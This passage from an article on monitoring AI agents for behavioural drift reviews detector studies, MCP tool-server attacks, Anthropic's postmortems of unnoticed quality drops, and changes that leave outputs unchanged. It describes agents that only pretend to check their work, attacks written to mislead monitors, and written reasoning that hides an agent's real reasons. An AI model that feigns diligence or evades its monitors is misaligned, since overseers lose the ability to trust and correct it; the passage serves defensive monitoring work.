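With the two larger language models tested, the monitor had an F1 above 93% for drift in all three fields, and at least 95.8% of normal runs raised no alarm. It was much worse at detecting pseudo-consistent runs, where F1 ranged from 0% to 98.4%, with a median of 18.2%. The best results came from desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows when a task is complete. In the other two fields, an agent carefully checking its work looked much like one only pretending to.

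The drift result is encouraging, particularly because one setting worked across all three fields. But He and colleagues ran the competing methods at their default settings, and one of them raised alarms on almost 97% of normal runs, so its detection rate can't be compared with the others'. Using default settings tests whether existing tools transfer to this problem unchanged, which is what He and colleagues wanted to know, but it doesn't show which method would be best at an equal false alarm rate.

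An alarm at any step also counted as a detection, even before the drift began, so the scores do not measure delay. The runs averaged only 7.9 steps, whereas a CUSUM takes 60 to 80 actions to detect the slow drift in the running example. Short runs also limit the evidence about false alarms. The 80 normal runs contain roughly 630 steps, so even no false alarms in them would show only that the ARL was probably above 210, far below the 10,000 that the first section's fleet needs.

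*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects agents that connect to outside tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. It records a server's first five calls as a baseline. Every three calls after that, a language model compares recent behaviour with the baseline and rates the drift from 1 to 5. The model is instructed that change alone is not malicious, which is a sensible way to handle harmless updates.

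The test of this feature had 16 trials of up to 15 calls each, in which a server behaved well and then switched to malicious tools. The full system stopped 79% to 98% of these attacks on average, depending on the language model. Most of the protection came from probing the server before use and checking its actions during each call. The comparison with the baseline stopped the attack in 1% to 27% of the trials.

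This was a test of sudden compromise, although the paper calls it drift. The design might also catch a slow change, because the baseline comes from the first five calls, but Zhou and colleagues did not test one. A baseline from five calls is also rough. In the running example, an average of five readings has a standard error of 0.045, almost as large as the 0.05 fall from 0.90 to 0.85.

In a separate test on harmless servers, the system wrongly flagged 2% of them with one language model and 29% with another, so the defence rates for different models are not directly comparable. In its favour, the study included attacks written to mislead the monitor, and the system stopped all of them.

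*SafetyDrift* (2026) covers part of the problem with a monitor that predicts when an agent's actions will add up to a violation. *SafetyDrift* reports detection and false-alarm rates across a full range of thresholds. The monitor detected more than 90% of violations, with false alarms on fewer than 15% of safe runs. A language model acting as judge detected 53%, with false alarms on 38%. Showing the judge three steps at a time raised both rates.

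*DriftGuard* (2026) tries to identify stored memories that change an agent's later behaviour. On its hardest benchmark, where about 4% of cases were positive, the best competing method had an average precision of only 13%. Average precision measures how well a method ranks the cases, so it does not measure detection delay.

*Who Drifted* comes closest to the procedure in this section. It ran an anytime-valid monitor and two classical detectors on the same data, repeated the test with 60 random seeds, and reported false alarms, detections and delay for each kind of drift. One classical detector kept false alarms to 8% and 3% on the two datasets, but caught a slight shift towards lenient judging in only 8% and 40% of runs. The anytime-valid monitor caught it in 97% and 83% of runs, with a false alarm rate of 3%.

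### Missed degradation in a live service

Two accounts from the AI company Anthropic show how easily a real decline can pass for ordinary variation. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, explains that three infrastructure bugs had caused the company's model Claude to give some users worse answers. No attacker was involved, so nobody was trying to avoid detection.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
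|---|---|
| 5 August | A bug starts sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server |
| 25–26 August | Two more bugs arrive, both affecting how the model picks its next word |
| 29 August | A routine change in how servers share the load sends more requests to the wrong servers |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, the routing bug affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2–4 September | Engineers begin fixing the routing and undo the other two changes for most of the affected models |
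| 12 September | They undo the last change for another model after further user reports |
| 16 September | The routing fix reaches all of Anthropic's own platforms |

The routing bug affected users unevenly. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. On Amazon's cloud service, the bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

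In the running example, an overall average would miss this. If the evidence for each affected request fell from 0.90 to 0.40, a fault in 0.8% of requests would lower the average by only 0.004. About 5,600 requests would be enough to distinguish that drop from random noise, but hardly anyone knows their baseline that precisely. Comparing different types of server at the same moment avoids the need for such a baseline, and the affected requests would show the full drop of 0.5.

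Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases, but its evaluations did not pick up the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with the routine change made that day. Anthropic later said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It developed more sensitive ones, and promised to run evaluations continuously on live systems and to build better tools for investigating user reports.

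In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new round of complaints to three more of the company's own changes, again with no attacker involved. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. A change on 26 March had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, so Claude seemed forgetful. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write more briefly, which made Claude worse at programming. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. The report does not give the share of traffic affected.

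Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like general inconsistency. The deletion bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The brevity instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version.

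Both cases suggest adding a row to the test grid for a fault that affects 1% of actions for three weeks and then 16%, with the results split by server, software version and user.

### Changes that leave the evidence the same

A change that leaves the distribution of an agent's evidence the same cannot appear in any of these results. The delay formula's measure of difference, I, is then zero, and no detector is more likely to raise an alarm than it was before the change.

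Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that approves 73% of credit applications. Its reasons for approving them could change while the rate stayed the same, and someone might then exploit the new reasons to get bad applications approved. A monitor that tracks only the approval rate would not detect the change.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring the agent's written reasoning as well. In their simulation, all ten normal agents stayed below the alarm limit, and all seven altered agents scored at least 3.3 times the limit. The data were artificial and the alterations large, so the simulation does not show how well the method detects small changes. They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so the written reasoning could stay the same while the real reasons changed.

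Measuring more things reduces this problem but cannot remove it. A tester can at least include runs in which the agent reaches its usual results for the wrong reasons, such as approving the right number of loans but for the wrong applicants. If the detector measures only the approval rate, the report should list those runs as never detected.
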